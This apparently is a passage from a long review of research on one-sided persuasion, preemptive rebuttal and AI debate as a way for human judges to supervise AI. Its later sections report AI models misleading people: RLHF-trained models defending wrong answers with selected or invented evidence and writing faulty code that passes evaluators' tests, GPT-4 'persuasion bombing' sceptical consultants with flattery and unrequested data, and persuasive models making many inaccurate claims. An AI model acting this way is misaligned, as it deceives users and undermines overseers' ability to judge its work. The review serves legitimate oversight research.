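In consultancy no opponent points out what the advocate has left out, so the judge has to allow for it. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people do this when they know they have heard only one side. To measure accuracy without knowing who deserved to win, they had some people, called jurors, read both sides' arguments in several legal disputes and decide each one. Others predicted how many of the jurors had favoured the plaintiff.

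In one dispute, a drugstore manager told a visiting union representative to stop talking to employees on the shop floor. The representative refused, the manager had him arrested for trespassing, and the representative sued for false arrest. His lawyer could call the arrest an attempt to intimidate the union, while the store's lawyer could say that the conversations disrupted business. Someone who had heard only one of these arguments could easily think of the other.

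People who saw only one side's arguments predicted too much support for that side. They were also more confident than people who saw both sides, and generally less accurate. They may have been more confident because a one-sided case is easier to fit into a consistent story. Asking people to rate the strength of the other side's case greatly reduced the bias, so they could apparently think of the missing arguments but didn't unless prompted.

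This seems to conflict with research that Penrod and colleagues review, in which people discount one-sided messages if they know that an issue has two sides. But both findings can be true, because people may trust a one-sided advocate less and still not correct their conclusion enough. So a judge who feels suspicious of a consultant shouldn't assume they have adjusted by the right amount.

Professional readers may do better. In a study that Stanchi describes, law clerks spoke their thoughts aloud as they read the largely one-sided briefs in an appeal over a mining company's fines. They were sceptical throughout and eventually rejected about 70% of the supporting cases the briefs cited. But they had briefs from both parties, and they knew from their legal training what a fair account of a case should include. Stanchi also thinks some of the arguments failed because they were bad rather than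 because they were one-sided.

Brenner and colleagues' participants knew that another side existed, but the participants in *The Illusion of Information Adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) had no such warning. The researchers asked 1,261 people whether a school that was running out of water should merge with another school. Some people read arguments on both sides, and others read only the arguments for merging or only those for staying separate. Those who read one side thought they had about as much of the relevant information as everyone else and felt just as competent to decide. Their recommendations were strongly influenced by which side they had read.

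### Missing items on a list

An objection missing from a list is harder to notice than a missing opponent. In the closest experiment, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (*Fault Trees*, 1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start. Its main branches were the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 failures each branch would account for. Another group saw the same diagram without the starting system, ignition system and mischief branches, so everything on those branches now belonged under "all other problems".

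| | Failures per 100 assigned to "all other problems" |
|---|---|
| Full diagram | 7.8 |
| Three branches missing, if people had fully allowed for them | 46.8 |
| Three branches missing, actual estimate | 14.0 |

People who could see the three branches attributed 39 of every 100 failures to them. People shown the diagram without those branches assigned only about 6 of those 39 to the catch-all category and spread the rest over the remaining branches. Experienced car mechanics also failed to allow fully for the missing branches, though they presumably knew that cars have ignition systems. Asking people to consider how complete the diagram was helped only partly.

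This is probably the best evidence that a long list can hide an omission. A list that looked complete was enough to mislead the people in the experiment, even without an advocate to trust or a belief to protect. The benchmark is other people's estimates rather than repair records, but participants failed to allow for missing items whether or not those estimates were right. An engineer reading fifteen well-answered objections is in a worse position than the mechanics, because the mechanics could have named the missing parts if they had thought of them.

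A critic who supplies the missing item should help more than a general warning that the list may be incomplete. Gehlbach and colleagues later showed some of their half-informed participants the arguments they had missed. Most kept their original recommendation, but enough switched that the group's final recommendations looked like those of people who had read both sides from the start.

The critic has to state the point well, though. In four experiments on two-sided disputes, hearing a weak case for one side often made people more confident that the other side was right, especially if they had first heard a strong case for that other side. This can be a sensible reaction, since an opponent with a better argument would presumably have used it. But it misleads people when a better argument exists and the opponent hasn't found it or has run out of room to explain it. If the AI has given fifteen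 good answers and a critic then says only that there may be some problem with timestamps, the engineer could end up more confident in the flawed script than if the critic had said nothing.

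## Human studies of AI debate

Unlike mock trials, studies of AI debate use questions with known answers. Researchers hide the source material from the judge and count how often the judge picks the right answer. They can therefore measure how well judges tell right answers from wrong ones, as well as how persuasive the arguments are. But these studies have mostly compared whole formats, such as debate and consultancy, without tracking how debaters handle objections. Their evidence on preemptive rebuttal comes mainly from their rules, their transcripts and their judges' mistakes.

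### One round and two rounds

The early studies used QuALITY, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly science fiction stories of around 5,000 words. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to read the passages and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument had at most 500 characters and came with one to three short quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer.

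The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look through the passage and pick one of the two answers. They saw the passage alone, with quotations, or with both quotations and arguments. They were least accurate with the passage alone and most accurate with the passage and quotations, so adding the arguments had no clear benefit. Judges who reported reading the arguments did no better than those who reported ignoring them.

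The writers prepared the opposing arguments independently, so they could answer objections only in advance. They knew both answer options and could have guessed what the other side would say, but neither writer tried to in the example that Parrish and colleagues print, where the question is what showed a space pilot's humility. One writer cites his surprise at being recognised in a smart bar, the other cites his indifference to a gold watch, and neither mentions the other's scene. Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need counter-arguments that point out specific flaws in the other side's case.

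*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested debate with an added round of live rebuttal. Judges performed about equally well whether or not they saw the debaters' arguments.

Both results may be due more to the set-up than to debate itself. Judges who can skim the passage for 90 seconds may learn more from it than from either debater. A debater who never faces a second reply also has less reason to avoid claims that such a reply would refute.

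### Longer debates between people

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges saw only the excerpts of a story that debaters quoted, and could keep a debate going for as long as they liked. The 19 participants served as debaters and judges, and 12 of them were members of New York University's debate team.

Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, without seeing each other's. They then took turns, with up to 750 characters per speech. After each round the judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue. The judge's score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the final probability on the right answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Ignoring the penalty for extra rounds, a judge who finished with 90% on one answer scored −0.15 if that answer was right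 and −3.32 if it was wrong.

Michael and colleagues chose simultaneous opening statements after pilot debates. They didn't want the first speaker to frame the whole question, or a dishonest second speaker to build a story around the honest one's case. The rule also makes preemptive rebuttal easy to find, because any objection a debater answers in an opening statement is one the opponent has not yet made.

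| Who argued | Judge accuracy in debate | Judge accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% |

The 10-point advantage of debate between people was statistically significant (p = 0.04). The small difference for GPT-4 was not, and it is weak evidence about current models because GPT-4 was a poor liar. In consultancy, judges accepted only 13% of GPT-4's false claims and 74% of its true ones, a gap of 61 points. Human consultants with false claims fooled the judge 40% of the time. If half the human consultants were honest, as planned, the overall accuracy of 74% implies that judges accepted about 88% of their true claims. The gap was then about 48 points, so consultancy was less reliable with better advocates.

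Human consultants quoted more of the story per round than human debaters did, yet judges learned less from them. Michael and colleagues suggest that a debater's claim gains credibility when a well-informed opponent can't refute it, whereas a consultant has to rely on quotations.

### Preemptive rebuttal in the transcripts

Michael and colleagues chose some of their published transcripts because they were interesting and others at random. Several contain preemptive rebuttals. These are too few to estimate an effect, but they show how people use the technique when they want to win.

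One consultancy was about a story called "Muck Man", in which doctors alter people's bodies to suit other planets. The judge had to decide the main benefit of becoming one of these "changelings". The right answer was efficient labour and shorter prison sentences, but the consultant had to argue for superhuman powers. In the first message, the consultant admitted that the hero wanted a shorter sentence, "which I'm sure debater B will cite", but said that the hero's real motive was to gain powers and take revenge. The judge pointed out that there was no debater B, but still went from 45% to 60% confidence in the wrong answer.

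The early admission helped the consultant again when the judge pressed for a passage about convicts earning their freedom. Having raised the objection first, the consultant could present the evidence for it as already known, by saying it was the evidence mentioned at the very start. In the last message, the consultant stressed having conceded the point "from the get-go".

The judge still found the answer, by repeatedly asking for the text missing between two quotations. The missing text said that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer fell from 75% to 10%. The consultant sent nine messages in all, while consultancies between people averaged four rounds. The judge succeeded by looking for gaps in the evidence, which is different from checking whether the consultant's answers were good.

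In another consultancy, the judge asked for the other side's case and got a weak version of it. In the story "The Cool War", a Russian spy named Pashkov sells weapons to two Cubans. He plans to use the Cubans as scapegoats, but the consultant had to argue that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans. After four messages, the judge asked what evidence a debater for the other answer would use. The consultant replied that the police catch the Cubans with the weapons, but called this a "tough sell" as evidence for the scapegoat theory. The judge's confidence in the wrong answer rose from 50% to 70%, and ended at 60% after six more messages.

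The consultant had left out two important passages from the story. In one, the Cubans say that "a fat little Russian" framed them, and in the other, Pashkov drops their stolen invoice in a stolen car. In a debate on the same question, the honest debater quoted both passages, and the judge was 99% sure of the right answer after three rounds.

GPT-4 got a similar request as an honest consultant on this story. It chose much stronger opposing evidence, Pashkov's remark that "We favor any disturbance close to the United States", and argued that the plot as a whole pointed the other way. Both replies give a point for the other side and then a reason to discount it. A judge who hasn't read the story can't tell which consultant picked the strongest opposing point.

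According to notes from the group's feedback sessions, participants had worked out this tactic. A dishonest consultant who is asked for opposing evidence can say there is none, but complying may work better, especially if the judge has begun to wonder why the other answer is an option at all. The objections in these examples were also easy to predict because both answers were given from the start, whereas an engineer with a new script has no list of what else might be true.

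### When an opponent is there to reply

In the debates, judges could compare a preemptive rebuttal with the opposing argument almost immediately. One question, about a story called "Cosmic Yo-Yo", was what gave a woman the right to claim an asteroid. The dishonest debater's opening said that nothing in the story suggested the asteroid's size was relevant. The honest debater's opening, written at the same time, quoted a line saying that asteroids up to a certain size belong to whoever is on them. By denying the objection in advance, the dishonest debater had made a claim that one quotation could disprove. After reading the openings, the judge gave the right answer a probability of 85%.

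A vaguer preemptive rebuttal also failed in a debate about how widespread an alien people was. The dishonest debater told the judge to be "super skeptical" of any definitive quotation from the other side, since it would probably lack context. The judge gave the other side 75% and complained that the dishonest debater had offered only general background.

An accurate prediction worked better in a debate about the specialties of a red doctor and a green doctor, where the options were "blood, brain" and "unknown". The debater for "unknown" predicted that the opponent would have quotations about the red doctor but none linking the green doctor to the brain. The opponent conceded in the opening speech that the evidence for that link was thin, and the judge gave the gap as a reason for choosing "unknown". That choice matched the answer key, although both options were wrong. The prediction may have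 helped because anyone could check it against the opponent's speech.

The dishonest side won one debate, on a story called "Jupiter's Joke", after attacking the right answer in its opening. But the judge ruled against the honest debater mainly for twice saying something false, once by misreading where some emeralds were hidden. Michael and colleagues had deliberately not told judges to apply the one-flaw rule, because even skilled debaters misread stories, but this judge applied something like it anyway.

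Honest advocates also use preemptive rebuttal. One consultant correctly argued that officials kept a man from landing on Earth because they thought aliens controlled him. The consultant agreed that the man was also the sole survivor of a disaster, but explained why that wasn't the reason. The judge's confidence in the correct answer rose from 50% to 80%, and then to 99%.

### Why judges chose the wrong answer

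Michael and colleagues also classified the reasons for wrong verdicts, allowing more than one reason per verdict. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies between people.

| Reason for the error | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| Judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| Honest side didn't use important evidence | 46% | 20% |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
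| Dishonest side played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| Debaters didn't respond to each other | 21% | 0% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% |

The list has no category for preemptive rebuttal. A preemptive rebuttal that hides an omission would more likely fall under missing evidence, as the one in "The Cool War" did, than under rhetoric and style, which account for only two errors in each format. Missing evidence was the most common problem in consultancy, but the table can't show how often preemptive rebuttal contributed to it.

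In six of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, the judge decided after one round, having read only the two opening statements. Neither debater had seen the other's case when writing these, so any answers to objections were preemptive and untested. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round.

Judges were also overconfident. In debates between people, when they gave an answer at least a 95% chance of being correct, they were right 88% of the time.

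### AI debaters and judges with opinions

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters on the same kind of reading question. Human judges who could not read the story were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. Both models wrote at the same time in each of three rounds, so in the first round they could only answer objections in advance. In the next two, they could respond to each other's earlier speeches.

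The researchers also selected for speeches that a judge model found persuasive, and human judges then became more accurate. This is mildly reassuring, because such selection should favour any technique that wins votes, including preemptive rebuttal. But debaters had to back their claims with quotations that judges knew to be genuine, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026.

In all the QuALITY studies, judges began with no stake in the answer. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) instead recruited people with mainstream or sceptical views to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Judges were more accurate with a debate between two AI systems than with advice from one, by about 10 points on the COVID-19 claims and by less on the climate claims. Those with sceptical views gained less on average than those with mainstream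 views.

The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study, like the participants in inoculation experiments, had prior beliefs. But the study compared debate with consultancy, so its results can't show whether answering objections in advance made judges harder to correct.

### Four techniques, used by either side

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues came closer to isolating a persuasive technique by changing how one debater argued while keeping the evidence and the opponent's speeches the same. They used four short detective stories with known culprits. In each, one AI debater accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Each side recounts the case, then makes its accusation, then rebuts the other side's. The judge reads only these six speeches.

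Each of the four stories had one ordinary debate and 16 altered ones, for a total of 68 debates. In each altered debate, one side used one of four techniques, and the side using the technique was right in half of these debates. Of 400 people who each judged one debate, 369 remained after the researchers removed those who read implausibly fast or couldn't say what the story was about.

| Technique | What the debater does | Shift towards that side, in points | 95% interval |
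|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | Adds a further reason, with more facts and explanation | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early point and measures everything against it | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | Uses one of seven errors of reasoning, such as a straw man | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
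| All four together | | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The combined shift is statistically significant (p = .002). None of the four is significant alone, since only 72 to 76 people judged each. The differences between them could easily be due to chance. Verbosity had the largest estimated effect, but it also added a reason and supporting facts, so judges may have been responding partly to evidence, as in the experiments on two-sided messages.

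The 8.6-point gain is an average across first and second speakers, whose results differed. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a technique and 49.7% when the second speaker did, and 8.6 is half of that 17.2-point difference. In the ordinary debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with that, second speakers gained 21 points from the techniques and first speakers lost 4. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so the imbalance may be partly due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that every debater would gain 8.6 points.

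Screening and rewriting the debates probably made the techniques look stronger. Liu and colleagues tested each altered debate on six AI judges. They kept it if at least one judge switched to the side using the technique and none switched away, and rewrote it otherwise. The human judges therefore saw techniques that had already worked on at least one AI judge. Training would select much more strongly for techniques that persuade judges, so the screening makes the figure less representative of ordinary arguments but perhaps not of arguments produced by training.

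The opponent's speeches also stayed the same whatever the first side did. The opponent could not correct the straw man or complain about the jargon, as the prosecutor did about the early admission in the drink-driving trial. The 8.6-point figure applies to a debate in which the opponent answers the argument but doesn't respond to the technique.

### Equal help for right and wrong answers

Liu and colleagues gave the techniques to both right and wrong sides, so their data can also show whether the techniques affected judges' ability to tell the two apart. The techniques changed verdicts but left accuracy almost the same. Judges picked the culprit in 37 of 72 ordinary debates (51%) and 153 of 297 altered debates (52%).

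Judges chose the side using a technique 174 times out of 297. If that side was right in about half of the 297 cases, the published totals imply that it won roughly 60% of the time when right and 57% when wrong. Without the techniques, the right side won 51% of the time and the wrong side 49%. By this estimate, the techniques helped right and wrong sides about equally, by 8 or 9 points each.

But Liu and colleagues' judges could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so preemptive rebuttal couldn't have reduced that ability much. Their accuracy was 51%, close to chance and far below the 84% in the debates that Michael and colleagues ran. They read only six short speeches and couldn't ask questions or request more of the story. The effect of preemptive rebuttal might be larger or smaller where judges usually get the answer right.

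Even judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Experience of judging debates didn't make people more accurate, and people who said they knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't.

### Who speaks first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the figures were 75% and 32%. If speaking order alone caused these differences, it mattered more than any of the four techniques.

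In the study by Liu and colleagues, the side accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of the stories and always spoke second in the other two. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% and 66% in the first pair and 51% and 29% in the second. Because the study never swapped the order within a story, it can't establish that speaking order caused this difference. The first pair may simply have had easier debates.

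Some evidence suggests that the first pair was not easier. When the six AI judges read the ordinary debates, they got 5 of 12 verdicts right on the first pair and 8 of 12 on the second, the reverse of the human pattern. Visitors to a mystery website who had read the full stories also found the culprit easy to identify in one story from each pair. The order effect may well be real, but its size is hard to estimate from only four stories.

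Judges seemed to favour the first speaker here, even though the second had the last word. An advantage for the first speaker would matter for preemptive rebuttal, because that speaker can describe an objection before the opponent does.

### Judges who noticed the technique

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether either side had argued in a biased way. In the altered debates, 30% correctly identified the side using a technique, and 11% named the technique. Judges who identified that side had ruled for it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

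Judges picked a winner before they answered the question about bias, so the results do not establish that noticing a technique protects people from it. People tend to think that the side they disagree with is the biased one, so some judges may have correctly named the side using the technique simply because they had already rejected it. Nearly half of the people who judged ordinary debates, in which neither side used a technique, also reported bias.

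Even if noticing a technique did protect judges, it didn't help them find the culprit. Judges who correctly named the side using a technique identified the culprit 52% of the time, compared with 51% for the others. The side using a technique was right about half the time, so distrusting that side led to about as many mistakes as it prevented.

Attention to physical evidence looked more promising. Judges who based their verdict mainly on it were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Most of this gap came from one story about a stolen necklace, in which a guest's pointed heels leave marks in the bedroom carpet. In that story, 85% of judges who relied on physical evidence chose the culprit, compared with 25% of the others, many of whom chose the innocent suspect because that suspect had a coat with large pockets. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical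 evidence did slightly worse than the others. Relying on physical evidence helps when the debate includes the piece that settles the question.

### No random test of preemptive rebuttal

Preemptive rebuttal was not one of the four techniques, and the debaters in this study had little chance to use it. Liu and colleagues describe the accusation speeches as a place to challenge competing explanations. But they instructed each AI debater to make an independent case in those speeches and not to "invent an opponent claim", which ruled out such challenges. Debaters answered the other side only in the final pair of speeches, after both accusation speeches.

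The openings contained something close to preemptive rebuttal. Each side's opening included facts that helped clear the suspect the other side was about to accuse, but the debater drew no conclusion from those facts until the rebuttal. All the debates about a given story used the same openings, so there is no way to tell whether including these facts early made the later accusation less convincing.

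The straw man is the tested technique most similar to preemptively answering a distorted objection. It was one of seven fallacies, and only 76 people judged debates containing any of them, so its separate effect is unknown. Its timing also differed from that of a preemptive answer, because the opponent had usually made the real argument before the debater distorted it.

None of these six studies randomly assigned debaters to use preemptive rebuttal. The 8.6-point shift is evidence that a debater's style can change human verdicts even when an opponent argues back, but it does not measure the effect of preemptive rebuttal. Preemptive rebuttal might work better than jargon, because it can settle a doubt the judge has. It might also work worse, as it did in "Cosmic Yo-Yo", where the opponent had the sentence that disproved the rebuttal.

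## Human studies of persuasion by a single AI

When one AI argues alone, as in the consultancy setups that debate studies use for comparison, no opponent can point out objections it leaves out. The judge has to think of them unaided, and people who hear only one side of a case usually give too little weight to the other.

Studies of a single AI persuader have involved far more people than studies of AI debate. But none of the experiments below compared an AI that answers objections in advance with an otherwise identical AI that doesn't. Most of them provide evidence about thoroughness, meaning how many facts and arguments the AI supplies. Thoroughness is easy to confuse with preemptive rebuttal, because answering an objection also adds a few claims to the message.

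### Facts beat other strategies

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 AI models for up to ten turns, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The persuasive effect was the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

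The researchers randomly gave the AI one of eight prompts. With a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible, and no other instructions, the AI moved opinion by 8.3 points. With a prompt to supply facts and evidence, it moved opinion by 10.6 points. The next-best prompt beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. The well-known techniques of moral reframing, which argues from the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which asks people to talk about their experiences, did worse than the basic prompt.

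None of the eight prompts tested preemptive rebuttal by itself. One strategy, which the study's preprint calls "debate", drew on the rhetoric of parliamentary speeches and may have led models to answer some objections in advance. The main results don't show how often models did this.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues attribute the success of the information prompt to the number of claims the AI made. They used GPT-4o to identify 466,769 checkable claims and had professional fact-checkers validate the method on a sample. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim per conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use information, compared with fewer than 10 under other prompts.

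The AI's claims were also less accurate under the information prompt. The fact-checking model rated 62% of them accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. In the combinations of model, prompt and training that the researchers expected to persuade most, the AI made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6 over all conditions, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

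The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

These accuracy figures describe individual claims, and a persuader can argue for a false conclusion using only accurate claims, as the message about the migration script does. Most of the political opinions have no agreed right answer, so the experiments measure the effect of a technique but can't measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones.

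### Slowing the AI down

Correlations between claims and persuasion could have other causes, so the next paper varied how much the AI could write. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues and had paid time to research them. After about eight hours of practice with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of them returned for a second study, in which the researchers also made some of the AI persuaders write at roughly the length and speed of a person.

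| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Persuasion compared with the unrestricted AI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

The restriction removed the AI's whole advantage over the coached debaters and cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. This is better evidence that quantity or speed matters than a correlation would be. The AI persuaders included models as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

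This result doesn't show which part of the quantity matters. An AI limited to 55 words per message has room for fewer facts and fewer answers to objections, and the reader gets a minute and a half to think between messages. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may leave people less opportunity to argue back.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation either. Coaching led the debaters to make 54% more claims, or about 4.6 per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which was not statistically significant. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims as they did and persuaded people no better.

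The researchers offer three reasons why more claims might persuade. Each claim might add a little to the effect. People might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, much as the car diagram looked complete to people who couldn't see the missing branches. Or a longer message might be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing. If that argument settles the reader's main doubt, the message works as preemptive rebuttal, even if the AI answered fifteen objections without knowing which one worried the reader.

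Participants could hardly tell when the AI made inaccurate claims. The share of its claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling well informed as accurate claims were.

### Evidence on answering objections

Two of the comparisons that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues made come closer to the question of objections, though neither was designed to test it.

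In the first study, some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. A single message can answer objections only in advance, while an AI in conversation can also answer the ones people raise. GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points with the message and about 9 in conversation, and GPT-4.5 moved it by 6.9 and 10.5. Live rebuttal may account for some of this gain of roughly 3 points. But the conversations averaged seven turns, so people also read much more material other than rebuttals.

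The other comparison concerns personalisation. In one version, the AI saw each participant's starting score and a short written explanation of their view before the conversation. This information was close to a list of the objections the AI would have to answer. Yet the average gain across all personalisation methods, including training on people's views and demographic details, was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than one point.

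So knowing a person's reasons in advance seems to have added little, perhaps because the AI would have learned them anyway once the person replied. Advance knowledge might help more in a message to a judge who can't reply, where a wrong guess about the judge's doubts would leave them unanswered.

### Right and wrong quiz answers

Quiz questions, unlike political opinions, can show whether a lone AI helps or harms a judge's accuracy. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question and earned money for correct answers. The questions covered trivia, illusions and forecasts. While answering, 354 people chatted with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 354 chatted with another person, and 180 worked alone. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the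 persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose the answer they were arguing for.

Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that the advice might not be helpful. The last two columns below are calculated from the published averages.

| Who argued | Chose the right answer when urged to | Chose the wrong answer when urged to | Discrimination | d′ |
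|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 43 points | 1.31 |
| Paid people | 85.1% | 35.4% | 50 points | 1.42 |

Claude was more persuasive than human persuaders, by 10 points when arguing for wrong answers and 3 points when arguing for right ones. Persuaders argued for each side about half the time, so quiz takers were right on about 71% of questions with Claude and 75% with a human persuader. Compared with working alone, seeing Claude's arguments made people more accurate when it argued for the right answer and less accurate when it argued for the wrong one.

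Much of this technique's apparent tendency to favour falsehood may be a ceiling effect. Many people would have chosen the right answer without help, so a better persuader had few left to win over. The measure d′, which tracks how well people tell right answers from wrong ones and corrects for this effect under its usual assumptions, fell only slightly. Quiz takers who chatted with Claude were mainly more trusting, rather than less discerning.

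Liu, Salvi and colleagues attribute Claude's advantage partly to its language, which expressed more conviction than the human persuaders' did. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues didn't find this in their political conversations. Their AI persuaders used fewer words of certainty and emphasis than people did, though also fewer hedges, and adjusting for these words didn't reduce the AI's advantage. The models and tasks differed, so conviction may matter in a short quiz chat but not in a long argument about policy.

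Claude's influence faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu, Salvi and colleagues think quiz takers became warier as they saw that Claude was unreliable. That is encouraging for judges who see many cases from the same AI, as long as they learn afterwards which ones it got wrong, but an engineer who runs the migration script may not discover the missing orders for months.

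### Explanations without new evidence

A persuader can shift a judge without offering new facts. Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, showed 320 people a table of facts about a person and asked them to predict an outcome, such as whether a student would pass a class. Everyone also saw GPT-4o's prediction, which came alone for some people and with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation for others.

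The explanations mostly discussed facts that were already in the table, but people followed GPT-4o significantly more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy didn't change significantly. In a further analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that people's reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as their reliance on right ones. People didn't follow GPT-4o more often when the explanation was extremely persuasive than when it was neutral, perhaps because they noticed the exaggeration.

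The design is close to the fair test of preemptive rebuttal suggested earlier, and an argument built from known facts increased trust without improving judgment. However, the explanations gave reasons for a prediction, and the researchers didn't vary whether the explanations answered objections to it.

In that experiment, GPT-4o was explaining its own predictions. In a 2025 study that Marusich and colleagues cite, Valdemar Danry and colleagues found that deliberately misleading explanations changed beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Unlike honest explanations, deceptive ones don't have to fit the facts, so they can include whatever sounds convincing.

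*LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024) describes AI explanations that defend wrong answers, and lists ten persuasion strategies to look for in them. One strategy is to present only facts that favour the wrong answer and omit or play down facts that favour the right one.

### Training a model to win approval

The models in these experiments were prompted to persuade, or at least to give a justification. Training could make a model persuasive even if nobody asks for persuasion.

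Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran a small version of the process in which people's verdicts are used as a reward. They trained a model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the persuader generated at least 12 candidate replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, regardless of its accuracy. With two open models, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points from a baseline of 7.3. Conversations contained about one more claim on average, and the share of accurate claims fell by 2.2 points.

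*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, 2024) studied ordinary training on human feedback. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. They approved more answers after the model was trained, though it had not become better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about long stories and 18 on programming problems.

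Wen and colleagues also looked at how the wrong answers had changed. On the story questions, the trained model defended them with selected or invented evidence. On the programming problems, it made fewer of the common errors that people usually check for, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

The programming result resembles a preemptive rebuttal that hides an omission, except that the model addressed the expected objections in its code instead of in an argument. An evaluator who checks for dropped connections and garbled letters finds nothing wrong and approves the script. The study doesn't report how often the trained models raised and answered objections in words, so it supports the general worry about training on approval more than the specific one about preemptive rebuttal.

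### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

*GenAI as a Power Persuader*, a study by Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues, describes what happened when professionals questioned a single AI. According to Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and sorted the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, gives the number of consultants as 244, which may include people who didn't challenge the output.

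When consultants asked for justification, GPT-4 usually defended its recommendation, in a pattern that the researchers call persuasion bombing:

1. It first added statistics and other information in support of its original conclusion.
2. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered the consultant and promised to be transparent, but kept the conclusion.
3. Under further questioning, it combined a wider range of appeals to its credibility, its reasoning and its rapport with the consultant.

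These replies were live rebuttals, since the consultants had already raised their doubts. The closest thing to preemptive rebuttal was the volume of unrequested material. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* reports that GPT-4 flooded users with data and analyses, which could overwhelm them and lead them to override their own judgment. Some of this material may have answered objections the consultants hadn't yet raised, but the published summaries don't separate such answers from further support for the recommendation.

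The study's logs are good evidence of how GPT-4 replied to sceptical professionals, but weak evidence of how those replies affected them, because the study is observational. It did not randomly assign some consultants to receive short, neutral answers, so we can't tell how many would have accepted the recommendation anyway. The consultants who pushed hardest may also have had the worst recommendations or the longest conversations, and either could make GPT-4's defence look more intense.

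Stephen Downes, who comments on educational technology, objects that the researchers studied a 2023 model and that the business case may not have had a correct answer. The second objection matters more here because, if several brands were defensible, GPT-4 was sometimes right to defend its answer, and a consultant who gave in was not necessarily making a mistake.

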